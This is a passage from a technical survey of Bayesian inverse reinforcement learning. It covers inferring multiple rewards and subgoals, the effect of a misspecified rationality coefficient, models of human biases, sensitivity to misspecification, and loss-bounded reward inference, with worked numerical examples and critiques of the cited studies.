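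For that test they generated random MDPs. They drew each task's rewards from a Dirichlet distribution and the parameters of that distribution from gamma distributions. A softmax demonstrator with β between 2 and 8 gave one 50-step demonstration per task. In results averaged over 100 runs with 20 tasks, their earlier single-reward sampler already found policies that beat the demonstrators, and the multitask sampler clearly improved on it. As the number of tasks increased, the improvement grew and the single-reward sampler slowly got worse.

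The data came from the hierarchical model itself, so its assumptions held exactly. The comparison also leaves out a sampler that fits each task on its own, so it can't separate the benefit of letting the rewards differ from the benefit of learning their distribution. A single reward for all 20 tasks still beat the demonstrators, so either the tasks were fairly similar or these noisy demonstrators were easy to beat.

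### Grouping demonstrations by reward

The hierarchical model gives every demonstration its own reward. If several people want exactly the same thing, grouping them and inferring one reward from all their data is more efficient. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had done this with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's reward. The user has to choose the number of groups in advance.

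Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, infer the number of groups by using a Dirichlet process as the prior. Under this prior, a trajectory joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a concentration parameter α:

$$P(\text{group } k) = \frac{n_k}{M-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new group}) = \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}$$

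Here M is the number of trajectories and $n_k$ is the number of other trajectories in group k. Suppose six walkers are in a coffee group, three are in a books group, and α is 1. A tenth walker goes to the library once. Multiplying each prior probability by the likelihood of that visit and normalizing gives a 68% probability that the walker belongs to the books group, 19% to the coffee group and 13% to a new group.

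The sampler alternates between the groups and their rewards:

1. For each trajectory, propose a group by the rule above. If the group is new, draw its reward from the reward prior.
2. Accept the proposal with probability min{1, L′/L}, where L′ and L are the likelihoods of the trajectory under the proposed group's reward and the current one.
3. For each group, propose a new reward
$$r^* = r + \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla \log f(r) + \tau\epsilon$$
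where f(r) is the prior times the likelihood of all the group's trajectories, τ is a step size and ε is standard normal noise.
4. Accept or reject r* with the Metropolis-Hastings rule, and return to step 1.

Step 3 is a Langevin move like the one in Krishnamurthy's sampler, but with an acceptance test. Choi and Kim's printed formula for that test has the wrong sign in front of the gradient, so a program that used it unchanged would sample from the wrong distribution.

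The gradient improves the reward of an existing group but doesn't help create a new one. A new group's reward is drawn from the prior without using the demonstrations, so the chain can be slow to find a missing group, as can the 2011 samplers that propose from the prior.

On random 8-by-8 gridworlds with three demonstrators, grouping had little advantage over separate inference when each demonstrator gave only a few trajectories, but it helped more as the data grew. The Dirichlet process version beat EM in these tests even when EM had the correct number of groups. It also took much less time, because EM refits every reward completely in each round.

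Choi and Kim then simulated three motorway drivers, with three trajectories from each. Two liked speed and avoided collisions but preferred different lanes, and the third drove slowly and sought collisions. The results in the table are averages over ten data sets.

| Method | Groups found | Value lost | Value lost on a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each trajectory | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
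| EM, at most 3 groups | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most 6 groups | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when the maximum number of groups was correctly set to three, because it often got stuck with only two. Merging drivers with different aims hurt performance far more here than keeping all nine trajectories separate. Correct grouping gave a smaller improvement, from 0.52 to about 0.35.

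The samples also serve as a prior for a new person's reward. This prior weights each known reward in proportion to the size of its group and gives the original prior the weight α. Choi and Kim simplify the calculation by replacing the original prior with a single point, the most probable reward given the new trajectory alone. Bayes' rule requires the likelihood averaged over the original prior, but the likelihood at this point is close to its maximum, so the simplification overstates the probability that the new person is unlike anyone seen before. The estimates for new drivers were still better than those from a single trajectory.

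The third test used the game Mario Bros., with three trajectories from each of four players: an expert, a coin collector, an enemy killer and one who avoided both coins and enemies. The adjusted Rand index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, rescaled so that 1 is perfect agreement and random grouping averages 0. The published assignments give an index of 0.63 for the Dirichlet process and 0.33 for EM. Choi and Kim count one mistake, a coin collector's trajectory in the expert's group, but their method also put one of the enemy killer's trajectories in a group by itself.

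### Splitting one demonstration into subgoals

A single person may also pursue several goals in turn. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the same grouping rule to individual state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. Each group has a subgoal, a reward function with a fixed positive reward in one state and zero everywhere else.

One method groups the demonstrator's actions by subgoal and allows only states that the demonstrator visited to be subgoals. This assumes that the demonstrator reaches each subgoal at some point. The program can then solve the MDP once for each visited state before sampling starts and never plan again. In each sweep, a Gibbs sampler draws a new subgoal for each group and then a new group for each action.

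On a 400-state grid with a single ordinary reward, this preparation took 15 seconds. Each iteration then took 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.27 seconds for Ramachandran and Amir's method. The subgoal sampler reached its lowest error within 20 iterations, or roughly 20 seconds including preparation, while the older method needed about 100 iterations, or roughly five and a half minutes. Michini and How warn that they hadn't optimised any of the code.

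The paper's formula for drawing a subgoal adds the likelihoods of a group's actions when it should multiply them. With addition, ten actions that each favour one subgoal by 2 to 1 would together favour it by only 2 to 1, instead of about 1,000 to 1. The experiments worked well, so the code probably multiplied the likelihoods.

In one test, the demonstrator visited four subgoals and ended where it began. Three methods that look for a single reward never converged, because no single reward based only on position explains this route, while the subgoal sampler found all four subgoals. However, Michini and How measured errors only on the recorded state-action pairs, so the test doesn't show whether the model predicts behaviour elsewhere.

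Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, argue that the model can't infer the current subgoal well in a new state. Its prior treats the demonstrator's actions as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, so the model can guess the subgoal only from how many actions it has assigned to each one. If the demonstrator took 10 steps towards one subgoal, 20 towards the next and 30 towards the last, the model gives the last subgoal a probability of about one half wherever the demonstrator stands. The prior also makes a stray action hard to distinguish from a real change of goal.

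Their own model makes actions more likely to share a subgoal if they are close together in space or, in a second version, in time. They tested the spatial version on random MDPs with 100 states and demonstrators who erred 10% of the time. When few states carried rewards, the spatial model and Michini and How's subgoal model both beat maximum-entropy and maximum-margin methods. With more rewarded states, Michini and How's model did much worse, while the spatial model stayed ahead of the other methods. Adding spatial information only after inferring the subgoals helped less than using it during inference.

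A change of goal can also depend on what happened earlier. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the past, to set the probability of each goal at each step. They applied the model to ten thirsty mice in a dark maze, where a mouse could drink at most once every 90 seconds and so had a reason to leave after drinking. The model inferred three rewards, for seeking water, returning home and exploring. It predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier switching model, with a log likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73. But it uses EM, so it returns a single estimate of the rewards, not a posterior, and the user has to fix the number of goals.

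### Dividing the sampler among processors

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, July 2026) presents a version of Choi and Kim's sampler that runs on several processors. This version updates rewards by a plain random walk instead of following the gradient. The tests were small, with ten 20-step trajectories for each type of demonstrator on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects.

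When there were two types of demonstrator, one that liked red and disliked blue and one with the opposite tastes, the sampler recovered the grouping exactly (adjusted Rand index 1.0). The maximum-entropy baseline scored 0, as it would on any such data, because it fits a single reward and so puts everyone in the same group.

Adding a third type, who liked black, lowered the index to 0.58. The default grid had no blue objects, so the blue-lovers could only avoid red, and their paths overlapped heavily with those of the black-lovers. Only one of 20 other random grids had all three colours, and the index on that grid was 0.48. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the types behaved too much alike. The two-type test seems to have used the default grid too. If so, it compared people who sought red with people who avoided it, which is about the easiest pair to tell apart.

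Perfect grouping didn't produce accurate rewards either. After rescaling to length one, the true weights were on average 1.355 away from the nearest inferred ones, compared with about 1.41 for two unrelated directions. The maximum-entropy baseline got closer, at 1.194. Some of this distance may come from differences in reward that don't affect behaviour, but the small step size probably also contributes. Each sweep changes a weight by about 0.01, so 500 sweeps move it by only about 0.22 even if the sampler accepts every proposal. This is small relative to the prior's standard deviation of 1, so the rewards stay near the random draws that started their groups.

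To use several processors, the program divides the trajectories among workers, runs one sweep on each and merges the results.

| Workers | Seconds for 100 sweeps | Speed-up | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 1.0× | 0.80 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 2.8× | 0.91 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 4.2× | 0.46 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 4.8× | 0.14 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 4.0× | 0.04 |

The merging step splits single groups into several because each worker changes the rewards independently and the program treats two groups as the same only if their weights agree to within a millionth. With 16 workers, the program counted 16 to 18 groups among 20 trajectories.

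Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest letting a single process update the rewards. This would also prevent a worker holding two or three trajectories from updating a group's reward without the rest of the group's data. The assignments would still be approximate. Katupilla and Lakshminath describe them as conditionally independent given the rewards, but under the Dirichlet process each one also depends on the current group sizes. The assignments would be independent if the sampler drew the groups' shares of the population as additional unknowns and held those shares fixed while assigning trajectories.

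### Continuous tasks

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most methods for learning several rewards work only with discrete states. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) tried the subgoal approach on five simulated robot-control tasks. With 30,000 recorded steps and a neural network for the reward, planning inside the sampler would have taken about 50 hours per Gibbs iteration, so they used a version without planning. Its adjusted Rand index was 0 on four tasks and 0.04 on the other.

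Their own method reverses the order. A neural network first groups trajectories by how similar the movements are, and a standard algorithm then learns a reward for each group. Users don't have to specify the number of groups, which is an advantage because the wrong number can make the grouping much worse. On a hopping task with three types of behaviour, a competing method scored 1.0 when set to find three groups, 0.36 with six and 0.13 with twelve. The new method grouped the trajectories perfectly on three of the five tasks.

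On an arm-reaching task with six goals, it found twelve groups, because the arm could reach each goal with its elbow up or down. Its index was 0.63, almost exactly what splitting six correct groups into equal halves would give. Someone who wants to reproduce a particular way of moving may welcome the extra groups, but they halve the data behind each reward when the aim is to infer what the demonstrator wants. A method that groups by reward can put two walkers who approach the café from opposite directions in the same group, because they have the same goal, but it needs a planner to do so.

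## How rational is the demonstrator assumed to be?

PolicyWalk, ValueWalk and QVIRL all require the user to choose β, and the user can't tell from the demonstrations whether the choice was right. Suppose a demonstrator picks the better of two actions 9 times in 10. Under the softmax rule, βΔ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, where Δ is the gap between the actions' Q-values. An observer would therefore infer a gap of 2.2 if they assumed β = 1, 1.1 if they assumed β = 2, and 0.22 if they assumed β = 10, and all three pairs of values fit the behaviour equally well.

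The same is true of a whole MDP. If the demonstrator has reward R and coefficient β₀, an observer who assumes β₁ can reproduce the behaviour exactly with the reward

$$R_1 = \frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}\, R$$

### When a wrong β does no harm

R₁ ranks all policies in the same order as R, so an apprentice that plans with R₁ does as well under R as one that plans with R itself. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that always preserves this order. Their result assumes unlimited data and no restriction on the reward. The demonstrator's β may depend on its reward function but must be the same in every state.

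Under a weaker standard, the inferred reward only has to give the right optimal policies. The Boltzmann model meets this standard if the demonstrator takes optimal actions most often, but some maximum-entropy demonstrators don't. Suppose one road leads to a junction with two exits worth 1 each, and another leads to a single exit worth 1.3. The second road is optimal, but with β = 1, a maximum-entropy demonstrator values the junction at 1 + ln 2, or 1.69, and takes the first road 60% of the time. An observer who assumes the softmax rule over optimal Q-values will wrongly conclude that the first road leads somewhere better. Skalse and Abate show that a model that assumes perfect optimality is even less robust, tolerating no error under either standard.

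β matters when data are limited or the prior is restrictive. If each reward has a normal prior with standard deviation σ, the product of β and the reward has a normal prior with standard deviation βσ, so halving β changes the inferred behaviour exactly as halving σ would. Halving β makes no difference if the prior is nearly flat or the data outweigh it, but a prior with hard limits can distort the answer however much data there are.

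Suppose a walker with β = 5 chooses among a café, a library and a park with rewards of 1, 0.54 and 0.10. The walker visits them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. An observer assumes β = 1 and limits rewards to between 0 and 1. Even the most extreme rewards permitted, 1 for the café and 0 for the others, give the café a probability of only 58%. These rewards still fit best, so the observer rates the library and the park equally, although the walker visits the library nine times as often. An apprentice using these rewards would have no reason to prefer the library to the park if the café were closed. Assuming β = 25 would avoid this problem, because it implies smaller reward gaps, which fit within the limits.

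With little data, overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. When the observer is deciding between "coffee" and "books", with a gap of 1 either way, a coffee lover whose true β is 0.5 visits the library first 38% of the time. After such a visit, an observer who assumes β = 5 would be 99.3% sure of "books". If β is really 5 and the observer assumes 0.5, a first visit to the café makes the observer only 62% sure of "coffee" when 99.3% would be justified, but this error shrinks as visits accumulate.

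A single β also fails when demonstrators share a reward but differ in skill. Suppose the observer sees a novice with β = 0.5 at a junction where the better road is worth 2 more, and an expert with β = 4 at a junction where it is worth 1 more. The novice chooses correctly 73% of the time and the expert 98% of the time. An observer that assumes the same β for both infers that the second gap is four times as large as the first, when it is actually half as large. An apprentice that could have only one of these gains would choose the smaller one, and more data would not help.

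### Tests and bounds for a wrong β

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues reported a test of QVIRL on gridworld demonstrators with four values of β, whose behaviour ranged from random to optimal. They trained QVIRL with each of the four values for each demonstrator, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and repeated each setup with 30 random seeds. They measured how much the learner and the demonstrator differed in the probability they gave to the optimal action. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less rational than it was. Overall, slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it.

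The argument about the prior would suggest this, since a lower β acts like a narrower prior and keeps the learner from inferring too much from a few actions. Brown and Niekum's loss bounds are also consistent with it, as they held for β up to 10 but were often too low at β = 50. However, the QVIRL test compares action probabilities, which stay the same when changes in β and the reward scale offset each other. The test therefore provides little evidence about how accurate the inferred rewards were or how well an apprentice would do with them.

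A bound from November 2026 seems to contradict the claim that a wrong β can be harmless. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments in which to request demonstrations, so that the inferred reward will work in others. If the demonstrator acts with coefficient $\beta_E$ and the learner assumes β, the demonstrator's own loss is at most

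$$\left(\frac{\beta_E}{\beta} - 1\right)^2 C$$

where C measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward in the most sensitive environment. The loss from planning with the inferred reward has a bound with two terms. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and the other is proportional to the demonstrator's own loss and never goes away.

The two results define loss differently. Villin and colleagues assume that agents maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to the entropy of their choices divided by $\beta$. The scale of the reward therefore determines how much randomness is best. In a single choice between rewards of 2 and 0, with $\beta$ = 1, the ideal agent picks the better option 88% of the time. A demonstrator with $\beta_E$ = 1.2 picks it 92% of the time and has a loss of 0.007, while one with $\beta_E$ = 1.4 has a loss of 0.022. An apprentice that maximises reward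 alone would learn the better option from either demonstrator and take it every time.

The bound also holds only when the mismatch is very small. When the features have length at most 1, the proof requires the true and rescaled rewards to differ by at most 1/(βH(H + 1)), where H is the number of steps in a demonstration. With the paper's experimental settings of β = 20 and H = 100, and a reward vector of length 1, the error in β could be at most 0.0005%. The loss may well grow with the square of the mismatch beyond that range, as it roughly does in the example above, but the proof doesn't establish this.

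### Inferring β along with the reward

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a prior on the rationality coefficient β and sample it together with the reward. Bajgar and colleagues leave this for future work on QVIRL. Sampling β protects the observer from being certain about a wrong value, but the demonstrations still determine only the product of β and the reward.

Suppose an observer has watched the demonstrator who is right 9 times in 10 for long enough to be certain that βΔ = 2.2. If the gap Δ has a standard normal prior and β has the prior density exp(−β), the central 90% of the posterior for β still runs from about 0.9 to 3.8. This range comes entirely from the priors, so watching longer will not narrow it.

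The trade-off also slows the sampler, because the posterior concentrates around the curve βΔ = 2.2. After 1,000 choices, the product has a standard error of about 0.1. If the sampler is at β = 2 and Δ = 1.1, proposing β = 2.2 without changing Δ moves the product by about two standard errors, and the sampler accepts only about one such proposal in nine. A sampler can avoid this by multiplying β by a factor and dividing all the rewards by the same factor, with the usual correction for the change of volume.

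A simpler remedy is to fix the scale of the reward, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's Dirichlet prior does. If the chosen scale makes the gap 1, then 90 correct choices out of 100 give an estimate of 2.2 for β, with a standard error of 0.33.

The same approach works for several demonstrators who share a reward, provided they face some of the same decisions. If the novice and the expert both pass through both junctions, the observer can infer from their behaviour at either one that the expert's β is eight times the novice's, and can then compare the two gaps correctly. If each demonstrator stays at a different junction, the observer has to rely on the prior to distinguish skill from reward.

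### Errors that have a direction

No value of β describes a person who consistently makes the same kind of mistake. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, represent many such errors as changes to the Bellman equation:

| Error | Change to the Bellman equation |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | A softmax-weighted average replaces the maximum over actions |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes get even more probability, and unlikely ones less |
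| Optimism | Outcomes with a high value get extra probability |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than gains of the same size |
| Myopia | The discount factor is smaller, or planning stops after h steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | A short delay costs a lot, but each further delay costs less |
| Duration neglect | The best moment of an experience counts for more than the total |

An observer who knows which change applies can solve the altered equation for each candidate reward and put the resulting Q-values into the softmax likelihood. *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) is an early example of building such errors, in this case false beliefs and time-inconsistency, into the model.

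An observer can easily mistake false beliefs for odd preferences. Suppose a walker goes to a café, not knowing it has closed for good, and then doubles back to the library. An observer who assumes the walker knew will treat the detour as a series of mistakes or infer that the walker enjoys that street. If the observer instead computes the Q-values from the walker's beliefs, the detour becomes strong evidence that the walker wanted coffee.

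A time-inconsistent person's choice changes as a reward gets closer. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away might be worth its full value divided by 1 + d. If a bakery is worth 5 and a library three steps beyond it is worth 8, then from five steps before the bakery the two are worth 0.83 and 0.89, so a walker sets out for the library. At the bakery door they are worth 5 and 2, so the walker goes into the bakery instead. An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal because it keeps the ratio between the two values the same at any distance. An observer who assumes softmax choices would attribute the conflict between the walker's two choices to noise.

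Some errors are rare lapses unrelated to the stakes. The softmax rule handles these badly because it treats serious mistakes as almost impossible. Suppose an observer is deciding whether a driver minds going over a cliff. If the driver minds, steering away is worth 10 more than steering towards the edge. If not, both are worth the same. With β = 2, the observer watches the driver steer away 25 times and then, in a moment of distraction, towards the edge once. The 25 moves away favour "minds" by about 34 million to one, but the slip favours "doesn't mind" by 240 million to one, so the observer concludes that the driver probably doesn't mind. If the model allows for a random action 2% of the time, the same record favours "minds" by half a million to one.

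One can also lower β for particular pieces of evidence. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for human judgements about which of two answers from a language model is better. Another language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias explains the judgement, and the reward model then uses

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - D)}}$$

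where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a judgement with D = 0.1 gets β = 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets β = 0.02. The training data contained three biased judgements for every sound one, and the resulting models were significantly less likely to prefer biased answers than models trained with a fixed β. Since this β is never negative, the method can ignore a biased judgement but can't use it as evidence for the opposite answer. It also needs some reliable labels, because Horter and colleagues calibrate one of their two bias detectors with 20 annotated examples of each bias.

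Memory produces errors of another kind. In *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025), agents act sensibly on beliefs that faulty memory has distorted. The test task is a maze shaped like a T, in which the agent sees an object, has to remember it, and must then go to the matching arm. The observer estimates the agent's memory limit as follows:

1. Keep a set of candidate memory limits and, for each one, many simulated versions of what the agent might remember.
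2. At each step, let the simulated memories decay at the rate that their limit implies, and compute the belief that follows from each.
3. Give more weight to the memories, and to the limits, that make the agent's next action more probable.

In simulations, this recovered the true limit from fewer than 100 steps. But Zhu and colleagues assume that the observer knows the reward, and infer only the memory limit and the beliefs. Inferring the reward as well would be much harder, because an agent that turns left may have forgotten the object or may prefer the left arm.

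### Mistakes that help the observer

A perfectly rational demonstrator can be uninformative, because the same behaviour may be optimal under many rewards. Chan and colleagues show this with a simulated driver that wants to merge between two cars. A driver that plans seven steps ahead merges in the same way however much it values speed, but one that plans three or five steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if it values speed highly.

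The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives the true reward. There were four candidate rewards, so an observer who had learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. With an accurate model of the driver, the observer's loss was 1.383 when the driver planned seven steps ahead and 0.690 when the driver planned three. In effect, the probability of the true reward stayed at a quarter in the first case and rose to about a half in the second.

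The pattern was similar in 20 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. With enough data, every error except loss aversion had some setting at which the demonstrator was more informative than a rational one. The comparison used the best setting for each error, and many other settings made inference worse. Optimism helped inference most. The best setting for the "illusion of control" was its opposite, a demonstrator who thought outcomes were far more random than they were.

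Random mistakes can also help the observer infer the reward. If one action is best under every candidate reward, a rational demonstrator always takes it, whereas a Boltzmann-rational one takes it more often the larger its advantage in value over the alternatives. But the observer can infer the size of that advantage from the frequency only if it knows β, which behaviour doesn't reveal.

An observer with the wrong model of the demonstrator loses far more accuracy than it could gain from the right one. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10, whatever the demonstrator's real error was. This observer sometimes did worse than one who ignored the demonstrations and kept the prior. In one gridworld, a short-sighted demonstrator takes a small nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The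 Boltzmann observer concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

The observer often did well with only a rough idea of the demonstrator's error. Assuming the right type of error but the wrong strength usually worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. It also usually worked better to assume that a demonstrator discounted too heavily when it actually stopped planning after h steps, or the reverse. All these demonstrators were simulated, and each had a single kind of error, whereas people probably combine several.

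### How much a slightly wrong model costs

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Two groups have reached very different conclusions on this question.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that when actions are continuous, one can construct, for any set of recorded actions, a demonstrator who is nearly identical to the assumed model but leads the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. This demonstrator's action probabilities differ from the model's only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. These intervals contain little probability, so the model is almost right overall but wrong about exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this case too contrived to worry about in practice.

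Their positive result assumes that the log probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward's parameters θ, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in the parameters then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where π* is the demonstrator's real policy, π̃ is the assumed one, and KL is the relative entropy between them.

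The constant c can be very small. For a softmax choice between two actions with β = 1 and an unknown gap in value, c is at most p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better action. If the demonstrator chooses it 99% of the time, 2/c is at least 200, so the guarantee is weakest for the most decisive demonstrators. The paper's bound on the relative entropy for short-sighted demonstrators is also loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a relative entropy of about 9, so the assumed model could give typical actions probabilities that are thousands of times too low.

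The experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In gridworlds and a simulated spacecraft landing, the reward error stayed small when the assumed model was close to the demonstrator. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people landing the spacecraft and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed people flew near-optimally misjudged where the landing pad was, and the error fell steadily as the assumed model got closer to the human policy. The pad's position was the only unknown, so the test couldn't detect errors that arise when several rewards explain the same behaviour.

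*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is much more pessimistic. It concludes that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small reward error when the observed policy is slightly wrong. The paper measures this error as a distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing every difference that can't change how they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if one is the negative of the other.

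The three-square gridworld shows why. With β = 1, the demonstrator goes right from B 50.4% of the time if the reward in C is 0.01, and 49.8% of the time if it is −0.01. The policies are almost the same, but the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. The two rewards are only 0.02 apart by the simple distance that Hong and colleagues use, but 1 apart by Skalse and Abate's. Each measure suits a different purpose. A nearly indifferent demonstrator loses little when an apprentice gets its preferences backwards, but a powerful apprentice that fully optimized the reversed reward would do the opposite of what the demonstrator wanted. The example hardly applies to someone who is right 9 times in 10, since a small error in the observed frequency can't reverse that preference.

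In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a discount factor close to the true one would give a similar ranking of policies. Their 2024 paper proves that this is not guaranteed. However small the error in the discount factor, there is some true reward for which the inferred reward is at a distance of at least 0.5. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised rewards. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities.

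Both results rely on very large rewards whose effects cancel. One can give each state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This doesn't change behaviour under the discount factor γ, because the additions cancel along every path. If the true discount factor is 0.01 lower than γ, the cancellation fails by 0.01 × Φ(s′) at each step, which can be arbitrarily large if Φ is unbounded. Similarly, an action that wins or loses 1,000 with equal probability is worth nothing on average, but it is worth 20 if the chance of winning is actually 51%.

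A prior with limits rules out the extreme cases. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, two rewards that differ in this way can have a Φ no larger than 20 in magnitude, so the cancellation fails by at most 0.2 per step. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction. The modeller faces a conflict because hard limits on the reward reduce the damage from a wrong discount factor but also turn an underestimated β into a wrong ranking. Fixing the scale of the reward and inferring β avoids most of this conflict.

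### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) shows that an observer can't also learn the demonstrator's biases from the data without further assumptions. In Skalse and Abate's summary of the theorem, one can't learn both a reward function and a model of behaviour from a single data set by preferring the pair that is simplest overall.

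In a single choice, only the product of β and the reward affects behavior, and changing the sign of both leaves that product the same. A coffee lover with β = 2 therefore behaves exactly like a coffee hater with β = −2, who reliably picks what it likes least. For the two to match in a longer task, the coffee hater must also plan to get as little reward as possible. A third explanation is that the walker has no preferences and just follows a rule that sends it to the café. All three explanations predict the same action in every situation, so further observation can't tell them apart. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much either, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a description, and the third explanation needs no reward.

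Inference is still possible, but some knowledge about the demonstrator has to come from outside the behaviour. Two assumptions of this sort are that β is positive and that people usually choose what is best for them, and few people would dispute either. Cases like the detour to the closed café or the stop at the bakery are harder, because it isn't obvious whether the person made a mistake or wanted the result.

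One option is to use more than one data set. Shah and co-authors (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks and concluded, according to Hong and colleagues, that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues add that the benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited, which Shah and co-authors attributed to their neural network planner. Another option is to observe the demonstrator in a task where the reward is known, as in Zhu and colleagues' maze, so that the bias is the only unknown. The observer still has to assume that the same bias applies in other tasks.

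Experiments with real people face a version of the same problem. To check an inferred reward, researchers need to know what the participants wanted. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers would have to infer this from what participants do or say, and that a wrong theory of bias would mislead them there too. Chan and colleagues used simulated demonstrators for this reason.

### Replacing the noise model with a bound

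Kim and colleagues don't model how mistakes happen. They ask only for an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses by them. For a demonstrator k, let $d_k$ list the share of discounted time that it spends on each state-action pair, so that its average reward is the product r · $d_k$. If the user declares that its loss is at most $\varepsilon_k$, the feasible rewards are those that satisfy

$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \qquad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

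where d ranges over everything that some policy could achieve. Rewards are nonnegative and sum to one, which gives the limit $\varepsilon_k$ a definite meaning. Linear programming can handle these constraints.

Suppose a walker goes to the café 90% of the time and to the library 10% of the time, and the user declares a loss of at most 0.05. Let the café's reward be c and the library's 1 − c. If the walker prefers the café, the library visits lose 0.1 × (2c − 1), so c can be at most 0.75. If the walker prefers the library, the café visits lose 0.9 × (1 − 2c), so c must be at least 0.47. Every c in this range is feasible, including the degenerate answer of equal rewards, unless the user adds a rule against it. The method doesn't rank these values by probability.

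Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can shrink but never grow. It must shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs that the others never visited. For example, if the others visited 100 pairs and the new demonstrator spends 10% of its time on new ones, a declared loss below 0.001 is enough to guarantee that the set shrinks, although a larger loss might also be enough.

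Kim and colleagues also prove two results about finding rewards that make the best policy optimal. In the first, if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy and their declared losses are small, then every feasible reward makes the best policy nearly optimal. The second result holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's constraint. This can happen when the demonstrators have different weaknesses and the declared losses are close to the real ones.

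Maximum-entropy inference can fail where this approach succeeds, even if each demonstrator has its own β to match its declared loss. Kim and colleagues construct data sets for which their first bound gets arbitrarily close to zero, while the maximum-entropy reward still makes the best policy worse by a fixed amount. This happens because a likelihood tends to favour rewards for whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. The examples were built to produce this failure, so they don't show how often it would arise in ordinary data.

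The declared losses now serve the same purpose as β, and they can also be wrong. If the walker's true reward for the café is 0.9, its visits to the library lose 0.08. A declared limit of 0.05 therefore excludes the true reward, and further demonstrations can't correct this. A limit that is too high only leaves the feasible set larger than necessary. As with β in small data sets, it is safer to assume that the demonstrator is a little worse than it is.

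The approach could also be combined with sampling. A flat prior on the feasible set gives a posterior that is constant inside the set and zero outside. The set is convex, so this posterior is log-concave and has none of the separate peaks that undermine PolicyWalk's guarantee. It would give the same density to a reward that only just satisfies the limits as to one that explains the behaviour perfectly.
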